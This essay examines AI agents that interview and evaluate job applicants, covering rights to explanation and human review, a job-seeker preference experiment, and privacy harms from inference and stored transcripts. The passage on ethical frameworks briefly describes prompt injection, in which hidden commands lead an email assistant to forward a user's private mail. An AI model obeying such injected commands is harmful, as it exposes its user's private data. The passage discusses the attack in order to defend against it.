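| Rule for Turner | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Rule for Turner and admit to tossing a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The first two options look equally good to the judge, so it is rational to toss a coin. But it would be irrational to admit this in the written opinion. Although the theories disagree about who should win, they agree that the case has a clear answer and that a ruling based on a coin toss is wrong. The judge tosses the coin, rules for Turner and writes an opinion about public necessity. The opinion leaves out the coin toss that settled the case, even though the judge was rational and had no improper motive.

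Cox argues that the same problem arises in less contrived cases, such as when a judge leans towards one theory or breaks the tie by asking who could better afford the loss. She concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives people no reason to prefer a human judge. She does not conclude that such explanations are worthless or that machines can provide them.

That goes too far as a conclusion about evaluation in general. Judges have to hide the coin because they must present their rulings as what the law requires. But a recruiter can say that two candidates were equally strong and that she followed her instinct. Cox also shows only that human explanations sometimes fail, not whether they fail as often as a model's do.

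A simpler reply to the argument from reasons is that most rejected applicants need much less than a full account of how a decision came about. If the hospital can truthfully tell the woman that it would have hired her had she been able to work nights, she knows what kept her from getting the job. An employer could check such a statement by changing only the answer about night work and rerunning the evaluation. The objection is therefore strong against unexplained decisions, including those that people make, but it does not rule out an AI system that can give such explanations.

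### Being heard by someone who can respond

The remaining argument is that people have a claim to take part in decisions that seriously affect them. To take part, they must be able to put their case, not just supply information, to someone who can be moved by it, perhaps by a consideration nobody had planned for. An AI agent can record and process what an applicant tells it, but no person is moved, so an interview with an agent is not a hearing.

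Psychologists who study *procedural justice* have asked why people care about hearings. Wang and colleagues summarise two accounts. In the first, associated with the work of John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in the 1970s, people want a say because it gives them some control over the result. In the second, associated with Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, people care about fair procedures because they show that others respect them and count them as full members of the group.

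Two studies suggest that people value having a say for more than its effect on the outcome. In 1990, Lind and two colleagues found that people judged a procedure fairer when they could give their views, even when it was too late to affect the decision. An earlier study by Robert Folger likewise found that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice without improving their outcome.

These experiments measured how fair a procedure feels. Whether anyone has a right to a hearing by a human is a further question, and Huq gives several reasons to doubt it:

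- The law rarely treats participation as valuable in itself. Legislatures change people's lives without hearing from each of them, and even a defendant who chooses to represent himself must follow strict rules about what he may say and when.
- The wish for a human listener may belong to a particular time. What seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation, and Huq suspects that the demand is "little more than an aesthetic preference".
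- Some people find it easier to talk to software. Users of Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, said that they did not feel judged.
- A person who accepts that the decision is correct but hopes that an official will take pity on her is asking for mercy, and nobody has a right to mercy.

Huq admits in a footnote that he has no complete answer to the opposing view that the state's moral authority depends on letting citizens take part in decisions about themselves. He finds this view unpersuasive but offers no theory of his own to replace it. The missing theory matters more for public benefits than for private hiring, since an employer does not claim authority over the people it rejects.

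The most moving stories about being heard are often about mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She overcame the error only because one official took the trouble to look into it. Her case is a powerful argument for letting people speak to a human while systems are as unreliable as they are now, but that argument would not apply if the AI were accurate.

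The objection has more force against a process in which no person ever reviews the interview than against AI interviewing as such. At the Philippine recruitment firm, a recruiter reviews what each applicant told the agent before deciding, so applicants do reach a person, though they cannot see how that person reacts. If recruiters don't open the transcripts, no person learns what the applicants said.

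Suppose the rejected woman told the agent that she had spent two years caring for her dying father, and the agent gave this the same weight the panel would have. She could then object only that no person knew about it. Some people would find that a serious loss and others would be relieved, so it is difficult to base a general rule on this objection.

### The case for a better decision

Huq makes the fullest case against a right to a human decision, such as the qualified right in European data protection law. He sorts the possible grounds for this right into four groups: the accuracy of decisions, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the decision-maker's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. He focuses mainly on governments that use machine learning for large numbers of similar decisions, but he counts hiring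 among the decisions suited to machine learning.

He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people and that adding a human reviewer can introduce new ones. The people who appeal may also be those with the most money, education or confidence, rather than those the system has wronged. He therefore thinks it is misleading to reason from one sympathetic case. Catherine Taylor may deserve to win her appeal, but a reviewer may also believe someone who doesn't deserve to win, and a needier person may then go without housing.

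He takes the social effects seriously. Automation makes it cheaper for a state to use its powers, and it favours large organisations that already hold a lot of data. Officials may trust software too readily, and rules written into software may not develop as rules do when people apply them to new cases. But he doubts that individuals deciding separately whether to ask for a human could do much about these problems. He thinks regular audits or direct limits on concentrated power would work better.

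Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The system would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the common standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He would not let machines make decisions that require ethical judgement, or decisions for which there is too little data or no measurable outcome to predict.

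In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the law professor Cary Coglianese restates this as a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He expects public preferences to move the same way. He notes that eBay customers who have used its automated dispute-resolution tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. He suggests that people might well prefer automation to officials who treat them carelessly or keep them waiting for years, and may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

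He may be right, but eBay is weak evidence. A disappointed eBay customer usually loses a small amount of money and can shop elsewhere, but someone who needs housing assistance cannot choose a different government.

A deeper problem, Cox argues, is that a right to a better decision assumes that people know what "better" means. Suppose the hospital is unsure whether to favour the applicant who is most likely to stay or the one who would gain most from the opportunity. Its engineers could pick one aim and build it into the agent, but that would settle an open moral question the same way for every applicant, however much was at stake for each. Recruiters would decide case by case and could change their minds.

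Cox calls this a problem about the *scope of choice* and does not claim to have a general solution. A self-driving car needs a rule in advance because it has no time to deliberate before a crash. Courts, by contrast, may exist partly to confront hard cases one by one. Hiring falls in between, since an employer has time to think about each finalist but not about each of a thousand applicants.

Her point also shows that the example of the perfect agent, which reaches "the verdict that a wise and fair panel would have reached," assumes that wise and fair panels would agree. Where they would reasonably disagree, no verdict is the accurate one, and better technology cannot settle who should choose.

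Huq shows that there is no general right to a human decision, at least on the grounds he considers. But a complaint can be justified without supporting such a right. A patient whose brilliant surgeon never speaks to her has good reason to complain, but not to demand a friendlier surgeon who is less skilled. Susienka defends a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases. (She lists Huq as a supporter of such a right, although he argues against it.) The two disagree about whether the loss she describes is ever serious enough to justify a less accurate decision.

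### What job seekers choose

Arguments like these do not show how many people would object even to an accurate AI, or how strongly. Most earlier studies could not separate such objections from worries about error, because they did not vary a system's accuracy and its procedures independently. Someone who prefers a human might assume that the human makes fewer mistakes.

Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to deal with this. Each of the 1,919 American job seekers saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which of each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The descriptions covered six features, which the researchers varied at random and independently of one another:

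- who makes the decision;
- the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%);
- whether applicants receive a meaningful explanation;
- whether they can ask for a human evaluation from the start (an *opt-out*);
- whether a human will re-examine a rejection (an *appeal*);
- whether an independent body audits the system for bias.

This design shows how much each feature changes the probability that people choose a system, averaged over all the other features. In the table, an effect of +0.156 means that the feature made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system. The last column shows, with a 90% confidence interval, how much each effect changed between systems that wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants and systems that wrongly reject 30%.

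| Feature | Effect on probability of choice | Change in the effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, human decides (compared with AI alone) | +0.287 | −0.046 (−0.067 to −0.025), both human options combined |
| AI screens, human decides (compared with AI alone) | +0.257 | as above |
| Appeal | +0.156 | +0.001 (−0.020 to +0.022) |
| Opt-out | +0.129 | +0.005 (−0.016 to +0.026) |
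| Explanation | +0.128 | +0.010 (−0.011 to +0.030) |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 | +0.012 (−0.009 to +0.032) |
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | +0.285 | |

Respondents valued involving a human about as much as eliminating two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. The bias audit had the smallest effect, perhaps because it checks results for whole groups and gives a rejected individual nothing to use.

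The last column tests why people value these features. Suppose people want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, and suppose it corrects half of them. For every 100 qualified applicants, it would reverse 5 mistaken rejections at a 10% error rate and 15 at a 30% error rate, so it should be worth about three times as much at the higher rate. An appeal with an average effect of 0.156 would have an effect of roughly 0.08 at the lowest error rate and 0.23 at the highest. That would be a rise of about 0.16, but the measured rise was 0.001.

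A small, statistically insignificant change may still be real if the study was too imprecise to detect it, so Wang and colleagues used an *equivalence test*. Before examining the data, they decided that any change smaller than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. A feature passed only if its whole 90% confidence interval fell within those limits. The appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the bias audit all passed, and the first two would have passed even with limits of 0.03.

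Each percentage point cut from a system's error rate made people about 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose it. If that trend continued below 10%, eliminating every mistake from a system with a 10% error rate would make people about 14 points more likely to choose it. At that error rate, offering an appeal of unstated quality made them 15 points more likely to choose it. This also suggests that people wanted appeals for reasons beyond reducing mistakes, though the calculation goes beyond the error rates that the study tested.

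The effect of human involvement did not pass the equivalence test. It was almost the same for systems that wrongly rejected 10% (0.285) and 20% (0.289), but dropped to 0.239 at 30%. The error-correction account predicts a rise, but the drop was not significant in an alternative statistical model. Wang and colleagues reasonably decline to conclude that people care less about human involvement when a system makes more mistakes.

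Respondents also slightly preferred a human who decides after AI suggestions to one who decides after AI screening. This preference stayed about the same when the AI made more mistakes, although it should have grown, because only the first arrangement lets the human see the people whom the AI would have rejected.

These results count against the idea that people value an appeal purely as a way of correcting errors, but they do not prove that people value it as a sign of respect, because Wang and colleagues leave open two other explanations. Respondents may have doubted that an appeal would work well at an employer whose system made so many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for one. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

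Another possible explanation is that respondents comparing two lists of six features in a short online survey just added up the good points. Working out how much more useful an appeal becomes when errors triple requires multiplying, and they may not have bothered. They would then show the same pattern even if they cared only about correcting mistakes. A study could check this by stating how many wrongful rejections each appeal process reverses.

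The experiment also provides some evidence about the prediction that people will get used to machine decisions. About 75% of respondents said that AI had already evaluated them. Human involvement had an effect of 0.269 among these people and 0.282 among the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Experience so far does not seem to have weakened the preference for human involvement much, although the experiment compared different people at one point in time, and attitudes may take a generation to change.

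### From what people want to what they are owed

In this experiment, cutting wrongful rejections from 20% to 10% increased support for a system slightly less than removing the option to appeal reduced it. If an employer buys a more accurate system but drops appeals to save money, applicants may therefore like the new arrangement no better than the old one. However, no job depended on these choices, and the survey presented every feature as free.

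The same preferences are weaker evidence of what employers owe applicants. People want many things that nobody owes them, including the job itself. They can also tolerate treatment they have a right to refuse, as workers do when they are used to a manager's insults. Even if everyone preferred human decision-makers, that would not refute Huq, who accepts that many people feel uneasy about automated decisions but denies that this unease creates a right.

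But preferences do matter to the moral question. Part of Susienka's argument concerns the attitude a decision process expresses towards people, which depends partly on how people understand the process. If most applicants take an automated rejection as a sign that the employer could not be bothered with them, an employer who knows this has a reason to avoid sending one. That reason will weaken if attitudes change as Coglianese expects. The change would not affect Susienka's claim that someone should understand and take responsibility for the decision, which does not depend on how applicants feel.

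The strength of the preference is also a reason to take the objection seriously, whatever its basis. Respondents gave human involvement about the same weight as a large cut in errors, and people rarely give up that much protection against a wrongful rejection over a matter of taste.

The basis for these objections remains unclear. Wang and colleagues point out that a concern for dignity, a wish for social standing and a distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same results. Researchers could begin to distinguish these explanations by offering applicants a choice between a person who listens but cannot change the decision and a person who can change it but never speaks to them.

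## What an evaluating agent does to privacy

Part of the privacy objection to being evaluated by AI agents would remain even if the agents made no mistakes. Suppose an agent correctly concludes from an interview that an applicant has epilepsy, which makes no difference to the job, and tells the employer. The applicant can still object that the employer learned about her condition at all.

### Control, secrecy and context

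People use the word "privacy" for several different things. One account, which the American scholar Alan Westin made influential in the 1960s, treats privacy as people's *control* over who learns what about them. Another treats it as *secrecy*, so that information is private as long as others do not know it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account, *contextual integrity*, holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, a patient who tells a doctor how much she drinks expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer.

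Secrecy is the least useful of these ideas for evaluation, because applicants have to reveal things about themselves. Once an applicant has told the agent why she left her last job, the reason is no longer secret. If privacy meant only secrecy, it would then make no difference to her privacy whether a recruiter read her answer or a stranger bought it.

Control is closer to what people usually mean by privacy, but an applicant has little control. The employer chooses the questions, and refusing to answer may cost her the job. She also cannot control conclusions she does not know the agent has drawn.

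Having more choices does not always make people feel more in control, either. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 Americans used an agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants first gave the researchers real personal information, including things they did not want the others in the chat to know. The researchers varied how much of this information the agent could use, and whether it asked for approval of every message, asked only when it detected something sensitive, or sent everything without asking.

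Participants worried most when the agent could use all their information. Withholding only the details they had marked as sensitive lowered the privacy concern score by 1.39, and withholding everything lowered it by 2.07. The score was 0.79 lower with an agent that asked for approval only on sensitive messages than with one that asked on every message. Users of the more selective agent also felt more in control and were better at noticing leaks, perhaps because people stop reading closely when they have to approve everything.

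This agent worked for the participants, while an interviewing agent works for the employer, so the experiment applies to evaluation only by analogy. Still, it suggests that a long form covering every possible use of an interview may protect applicants less than asking them at the right moment, for example, whether to leave a remark about illness out of the report.

Contextual integrity fits evaluation best because it accepts that applicants must reveal a good deal and then asks where the information goes. It describes each flow by five parameters:

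- the *sender*;
- the *recipient*;
- the *subject*, meaning the person whom the information is about;
- the *type of information*;
- the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence" or "only to fill this job".

Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

### Where one transcript goes

Suppose a woman applies to work at a hotel's front desk. She tells an interviewing agent that she left her last job because the night shifts were wearing her out. She knows that she is talking to an AI agent and that a recruiter will review the interview, but nobody has told her anything else. She is the subject of every flow in the table.

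| Use of the transcript | Sender and recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | Departure from what she could expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Applicant to hotel, through the agent | Her own account of her work | To be considered for this job | None |
| Scoring | Agent to recruiter | A rating and conclusions about her | To be considered for this job | Type: the report may contain things she never said |
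| Storage | Recruiter to the hotel's or software company's archive | Recording, transcript and score | To keep after the hotel has filled the job | Principle: the original purpose has ended |
| Reuse for another vacancy | Archive to another manager or employer | Transcript and score | To fill a job she did not apply for | Principle, and also recipient if the employer is different |
| Training a model | Archive to the model's developer | Her words and the hiring result | To improve a product that evaluates other people | Recipient and principle: her application gains nothing |

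The same flow of information can be normal in one setting and surprising in another. The Philippine recruitment firm fills jobs for many clients, so an applicant there might well expect a second client to see her results, and welcome it. An applicant to the hotel has no reason to expect that.

Nissenbaum treats a departure from expectations as a warning rather than proof of a wrong, and then asks whether the new flow of information is fair to the people involved and serves the purposes of the setting. Keeping the transcript for several months passes this test fairly easily, because a rejected applicant may want to challenge the decision and an auditor may need to look for bias. Training a model on it is harder to defend, because the hotel could fill the job just as well without doing so, although later applicants might benefit from a more accurate model.

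The question about purposes also helps the account avoid a weakness of theories that rely on expectations alone. If every employer began to train models on interviews, applicants would soon expect it, and the practice would then be acceptable under such a theory.

### Collecting more than the decision needs

A simple test for excessive collection is whether the decision would be worse without the information. The hotel needs to know whether the applicant can work weekends, but it does not need a video of her face to find out. A recording of her voice could be relevant if she will answer the phone all day, but not if she will clean rooms.

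AI agents make excessive collection more likely because asking another question takes almost no effort. A recruiter with 15 minutes drops most side topics, while an agent can pursue them with thousands of applicants. Open conversation also brings out information that no application form would request. When the hotel's applicant says that night shifts were wearing her out, the agent may naturally ask why, and the honest answer may be medical. A fixed interview guide limits the agent's questions, but people can still reveal such information in their replies.

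Some of the material may never inform a human decision. Two of the hiring studies discussed earlier found that recruiters rarely open recordings or transcripts. An employer in that position could still have reason to keep transcripts in case someone complains, but it would struggle to explain why it also needs video.

### Inferring what the applicant never said

Limiting an agent's questions does not protect people's privacy if the agent can infer the answers. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) asked language models to guess eight attributes, including location, income, age and sex, from comments by 520 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to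 Melbourne.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models probably do at least as well. But the test covered only attributes that human annotators had identified with some confidence, so the success rate on ordinary text would be lower. An interview may still reveal more than a set of Reddit comments, because the agent can ask follow-up questions.

The eight attributes did not include health, and good results on common attributes do not carry over to rare ones. Suppose an agent flags applicants who seem to have a particular health condition, which 5% of applicants have. Its *sensitivity* is 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of those with the condition. Its *specificity* is also 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. The probability that a flagged applicant has the condition is:

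(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

Most flags are wrong because people without the condition outnumber people with it by 19 to 1. The table shows what happens to 10,000 applicants as the agent improves.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 90% and 99% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
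| 99% and 99% | 495 | 95 | 84% |
| 100% and 100% | 500 | 0 | 100% |

The original agent exposes 450 people and mislabels 950. Making it more accurate removes the mislabelling but exposes slightly more people, so it addresses only the part of the objection that is about errors. The mislabelled applicants have a privacy problem too, because they cannot correct the flag without discussing their health with an employer.

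An employer might be tempted to act on even the least accurate version. A flagged applicant is more than six times as likely as the average applicant to have the condition, and a cautious manager with plenty of other candidates may not care that the flag is probably wrong. Instructing the agent to leave health out of its report would stop the manager from seeing the agent's guess, but the guess could still affect the applicant's score.

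### Disabled job seekers and the choice to disclose

This kind of inference takes away a decision that some people make with great care. For *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) spoke to 19 disabled people in the United States who had looked for work in the previous three years. Eleven took part in five focus groups and eight in individual interviews. Their disabilities included blindness, chronic illness, dyslexia and autism. Nine participants had experience of AI interviews.

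The study was about interviews in which candidates record answers to fixed questions and software assesses their words, voice or facial behaviour. The researchers explained the technology in stages and asked participants for their reactions after each one. They first showed a marketing video from HireVue, which sells such interviews, then described what the software measures, and then how it turns the measurements into scores for qualities such as excitement.

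All the participants viewed the systems negatively. Many had developed ways of handling disclosure in ordinary interviews. Some kept their disability to themselves, while others mentioned it deliberately to see whether the interviewer reacted awkwardly, which helped them judge the workplace. People with visible disabilities could not hide them, but they could steer the conversation back to their skills. Software that detects disability automatically would remove these options. One participant said it "would take away their option to disclose".

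Participants also wanted to know where their recordings would go and whether companies would use them to train models. Several said they would become more guarded, even about jobs or education that might hint at a disability, though they recognised that this could hurt their chances. They suggested payment, legal agreements and anonymisation as remedies, but most expected to have little say.

Kameswaran and colleagues interpret AI interviews as surveillance that sorts people. Employers usually monitor staff to influence their behavior, whereas these systems help decide who gets hired. Candidates know that the software is recording them but not what it is screening for.

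The study is better evidence of what people fear losing than of how many people fear it or how often the loss happens. Some participants started worrying about their data only after the researchers had described the systems. That description may have been partly out of date, since HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces. The researchers write that platforms such as HireVue can detect disability automatically, but say it is unclear how. None of the participants who had tried AI interviews had succeeded in them, though a study of this kind cannot show why.

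The objection about disclosure also applies to agents that don't analyze faces. American employers generally may not ask about a disability before making a job offer. If an agent infers a disability from an applicant's answer about night shifts, the employer gets information it was not allowed to ask for.

### Memory that does not fade

A remark that did little harm during an interview can matter more later if the agent stores it. In the generative agent design described earlier, a memory's recency score falls to about 3% of its original value after 30 days without retrieval, but its importance and relevance scores do not fall with age. An important old remark about the current subject can therefore still score almost 2 out of 3, well ahead of a trivial remark from that morning.

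The agent's conclusions can also remain after the evidence for them is deleted. If an employer deleted the imaginary warehouse applicant's original words but kept the agent's inference that she was "unlikely to accept irregular hours", the inference would be harder to challenge, because nobody could check what she had said. It might also be out of date, because her circumstances could have changed.

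Training a model on the transcript makes deletion even harder. Training slightly changes a very large set of numbers inside the model, and a developer cannot look up one applicant's contribution and erase it.

Lasting records do not require a language model. Pymetrics, for example, reused applicants' game results for 330 days. An expiry date at least limits the harm. The employer could set a similar one for transcripts, but it would also have to cover the stored conclusions.

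### Passing the results on: *Kistler v. Eightfold*

A lawsuit against the recruitment software company Eightfold AI may decide what American applicants can do when a company they have never dealt with scores them. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued in a California state court in January 2026. The case has since moved to federal court, according to *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

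Unlike the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, they do not claim that the software discriminates. They argue that its results are *consumer reports*, the legal category that includes credit reports and background checks. Congress created the category in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, when companies were compiling files on Americans' drinking, marriages and morals. As Kistler and Bhaumik's complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), sets out, a consumer report has three elements:

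- a consumer reporting agency communicates it;
- it bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life;
- someone uses it, or expects to use it, to help decide whether that person is eligible for credit, insurance or employment.

A consumer reporting agency is, roughly, a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply such reports to others.

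If the Act applies, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The agency must take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and investigate anything the person disputes.

Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold combines applications with data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and also collects location data and records of online activity. The software then produces a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. They quote a privacy policy under which the company may infer an applicant's "attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". They also say Eightfold can keep an applicant's data and use it to evaluate her for other jobs, or to evaluate other people.

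Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. She applied for two jobs at PayPal through Eightfold's system in December 2025 and did not get an interview. She says nobody gave her a copy of any report or a chance to correct it.

Eightfold rejects the comparison with a credit bureau. In April it argued that the Act does not cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use, the legal news service MLex reported in *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July it added that it does not compile files on applicants from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the question as undecided on October 1.

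If Eightfold only processes what an applicant gave to one employer, it looks like a supplier of office software, and the employer does the evaluating. It looks more like a background-check company if it adds information from elsewhere. In 2024, guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, suggested that collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could be enough to count as assembling or evaluating information. The government later withdrew that guidance, as TechSpot's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* notes.

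An agent that interviews someone for one employer and reports only to that employer is close to Eightfold's description of itself. A company that kept the interview and supplied a score to a second employer would be much closer to a reporting agency. A ruling against Eightfold based on its use of outside data might therefore not apply to many AI interviews.

Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would solve only part of the privacy problem. The right to see and dispute a report would help the 950 people the hypothetical agent wrongly flagged, but the 450 it flagged correctly would have nothing to correct.

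### Human interviewers infer and remember too

A defender of AI evaluation could fairly reply that nobody can judge a person without learning about them. Human interviewers also notice accents, wedding rings and signs of pregnancy. They remember awkward answers, write notes and talk to colleagues.

This reply defeats any objection to collecting personal information as such. Contextual integrity never supported that objection, because applicants are expected to tell interviewers about relevant experience. The reply also shows that human evaluation can expose private information. A recruiter who meets a wheelchair user sees the wheelchair, while an agent that interviews the same person by phone may never learn about it. A participant in Kameswaran and colleagues' study described human interviewers who kept bringing up his back instead of his work.

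The reply is much weaker for what happens after the interview. A recruiter's impression usually fades, and she can't give a colleague an exact copy of it, but an agent's transcript and conclusions stay the same. An employer can search thousands of them or send them to another company in seconds. It can also keep a database record of inferences that would otherwise have been one person's passing suspicions.

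These differences come mostly from how employers and software companies set up their systems. An employer could use an agent with no long-term memory, limit its reports to the stated requirements of the job, and delete the transcript once the deadline for complaints has passed. It can't erase a recruiter's memory. A well-designed agent could therefore protect an applicant's privacy better than a person would, but the applicant would usually have to trust the employer's account of how the agent was set up.

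## How ethical frameworks for generative agents treat privacy

Applicants would have to take less on trust if employers followed clear rules about what an evaluating agent may infer, keep and pass on. Researchers began proposing rules for generative agents in 2023, but mostly for other uses, such as restaurant-booking assistants, companions and simulated survey respondents. Many of the proposals are also two or three years old, from a time when agents could do far less.

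### What the frameworks cover

The 2023 paper on the simulated town ends with four ethical risks: people could grow attached to agents, agents could make harmful mistakes, bad actors could use them to deceive, and designers could consult them in place of real people. The paper does not list privacy as a risk, and the town's invented characters had no privacy to protect. But it also suggests a home agent that would learn when a real user wakes up and adjust the music and lighting to her mood.

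Three works from 2024 have a broader scope. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar considers how agents could change society within five to ten years. In *On the Ethical Considerations of Generative Agents*, the Cambridge computer scientists Diamond and Banerjee review earlier work and add concerns of their own. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report led by Iason Gabriel, includes a chapter on privacy by Andrew Trask, Geoff Keeling and colleagues.

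Some of the researchers who built the simulated town later simulated real people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI agent to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had language models answer surveys as those people would. They drew up access rules for this "agent bank" and added to them in a policy brief, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025). The 2026 survey of AI judges by You and colleagues, the most recent of these works, includes a short passage on privacy.

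| Framework | Whose privacy | Consent | Inference | Stored memory | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town (2023) | Not discussed | Not discussed | Wrong guesses about a user can do harm | Platforms should log inputs and outputs | Only platforms can act on the log |
| Lazar (2024) | The user | Approving every action is safer but defeats the purpose | Better to ask users than to guess from behaviour | Companions may recall everything | None proposed |
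| Diamond and Banerjee (2024) | The user, briefly | Not discussed | Discussed only as a source of misinformation | Makes agents more attractive to hijackers | None proposed |
| Trask and colleagues (2024) | Users and non-users | Not enough alone | Can violate privacy even when correct | Gives attackers more to steal | For users, in another chapter |
| Park and colleagues (2024, 2025) | The person simulated | Detailed, and people can withdraw it | Deliberately built in | Raw interviews stay with the team | Withdrawal and deletion, with a proposed log of uses |
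| You and colleagues (2026) | Mainly the judge's user | Not discussed | A risk if unauthorized | A leak risk, but future judges should manage more of it | None proposed |

None of the six sets out protections specifically for people whom an agent evaluates. The chapter by Trask and colleagues, which covers people who never chose to use an agent, and the rules for the agent bank come closest.

### Why users come first

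An assistant works for a user, so its designers ask what that user would want. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) uses a definition of assistants as agents that act for a user "in line with the user's expectations". The project designs assistants that fill in forms and share only information appropriate to the context. Such an assistant might leave an applicant's illness out of a job application that did not call for it, but it would no longer protect the applicant once the employer had the form.

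Lazar also writes about the user's privacy. He imagines a companion that remembers everything a person has told it since their teens, hosted by a company that could be sold. He also describes *prompt injection*, in which someone hides commands in material that an agent reads. An email assistant attacked this way could forward all its user's private mail to a stranger. Asking the user to approve each action would prevent this but remove much of the benefit of having an assistant.

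He also suggests, more hopefully, that agents could reduce surveillance. Today's recommendation systems track what millions of people click on to infer what each of them likes. An agent could instead ask its user and, if it ran on the user's own device, would not have to share the answers with a large company.

Both parts of this idea work differently when the user is an employer. The employer uses the conversation to collect information about the applicant, and running the agent on the employer's own computers gives the employer sole control of the transcript. That might keep the transcript away from a software company, which would help the applicant somewhat, but she would still have no control over it.

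Diamond and Banerjee discuss eight concerns under separate headings:

- treating agents as human and so misreading experiments that use them;
- emotional attachment;
- too much trust;
- malicious use;
- hijacking;
- the loss of jobs;
- exploitation in the mining and manufacture of hardware;
- environmental damage.

The paper has no separate heading for privacy. According to its summary of Lazar, he warns that agents may worsen "user privacy and security". Privacy comes up again in the discussion of hijacking, because a hijacked agent may have access to more sensitive information than other AI tools. The paper says its list is not exhaustive, so the lack of a heading does not mean that it treats privacy as unimportant.

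Their remedies for hijacking are more useful to applicants than this brief treatment suggests. They propose that a human should confirm access to sensitive information, and that developers should not use generative agents where a hijacked one could do serious damage. The second remedy protects applicants regardless of who the agent's user would have been, because an agent that an employer never installs cannot leak their answers.

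Trask and colleagues extend privacy protection furthest beyond the user. They adopt contextual integrity, partly because it covers "users and non-users alike", whereas relying on consent means following one party's wishes at a time. In their example, two assistants choose a restaurant for their users. One reveals that the restaurant must be near a sexual health clinic because its user's partner has an appointment there. The partner never used the assistant and never agreed to anything, but the disclosure still wrongs them.

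The partner's position resembles an applicant's, except that the assistant could have booked dinner without mentioning the partner, while an agent that evaluates an applicant has to report on her. It is therefore clear how the norm against oversharing applies to the restaurant booking, but less clear how it applies to hiring, where people may disagree about what the employer needs to know. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreements are common and that building an assistant that reliably follows these norms is an unsolved research problem.

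### Conclusions nobody stated

Trask and colleagues also give the fullest account of inference. An assistant may correctly infer a person's sexual orientation or financial position, and the person may still feel violated. It may also guess wrongly, or guess correctly without enough evidence to justify the conclusion. They ask, but do not answer, whether an agent may share such inferences with others at all, how good the evidence would have to be, and how the agent should signal that it inferred something rather than being told it.

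An evaluating agent could easily adopt the last of these ideas. Its report on the hotel applicant could label what she said, that night shifts were wearing her out, separately from what the agent concluded about her health. A recruiter would then know which statements to doubt, but could still read the conclusion about her health, so the labels would address mistakes better than they would protect her privacy.

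Park and colleagues, by contrast, wanted their agents to find what participants had left unsaid. A language model read each interview four times, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and recorded its conclusions each time. As the psychologist, it inferred that one man strongly desired personal freedom, partly because he was frustrated with his overprotective mother. This is harmless in a study of social attitudes, but a prospective manager who read it in a file could reject him for a closely supervised job.

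A later revision of the paper shows how much an interview reveals about a person. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, then had a 2026 model predict each person's answers to the rest.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
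| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview closed almost half the gap between the demographic prediction and the person's own consistency. This gain was real but limited, since guessing the most common answer was already right more often than not. Some predictions also came from ordinary reasoning, such as inferring that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

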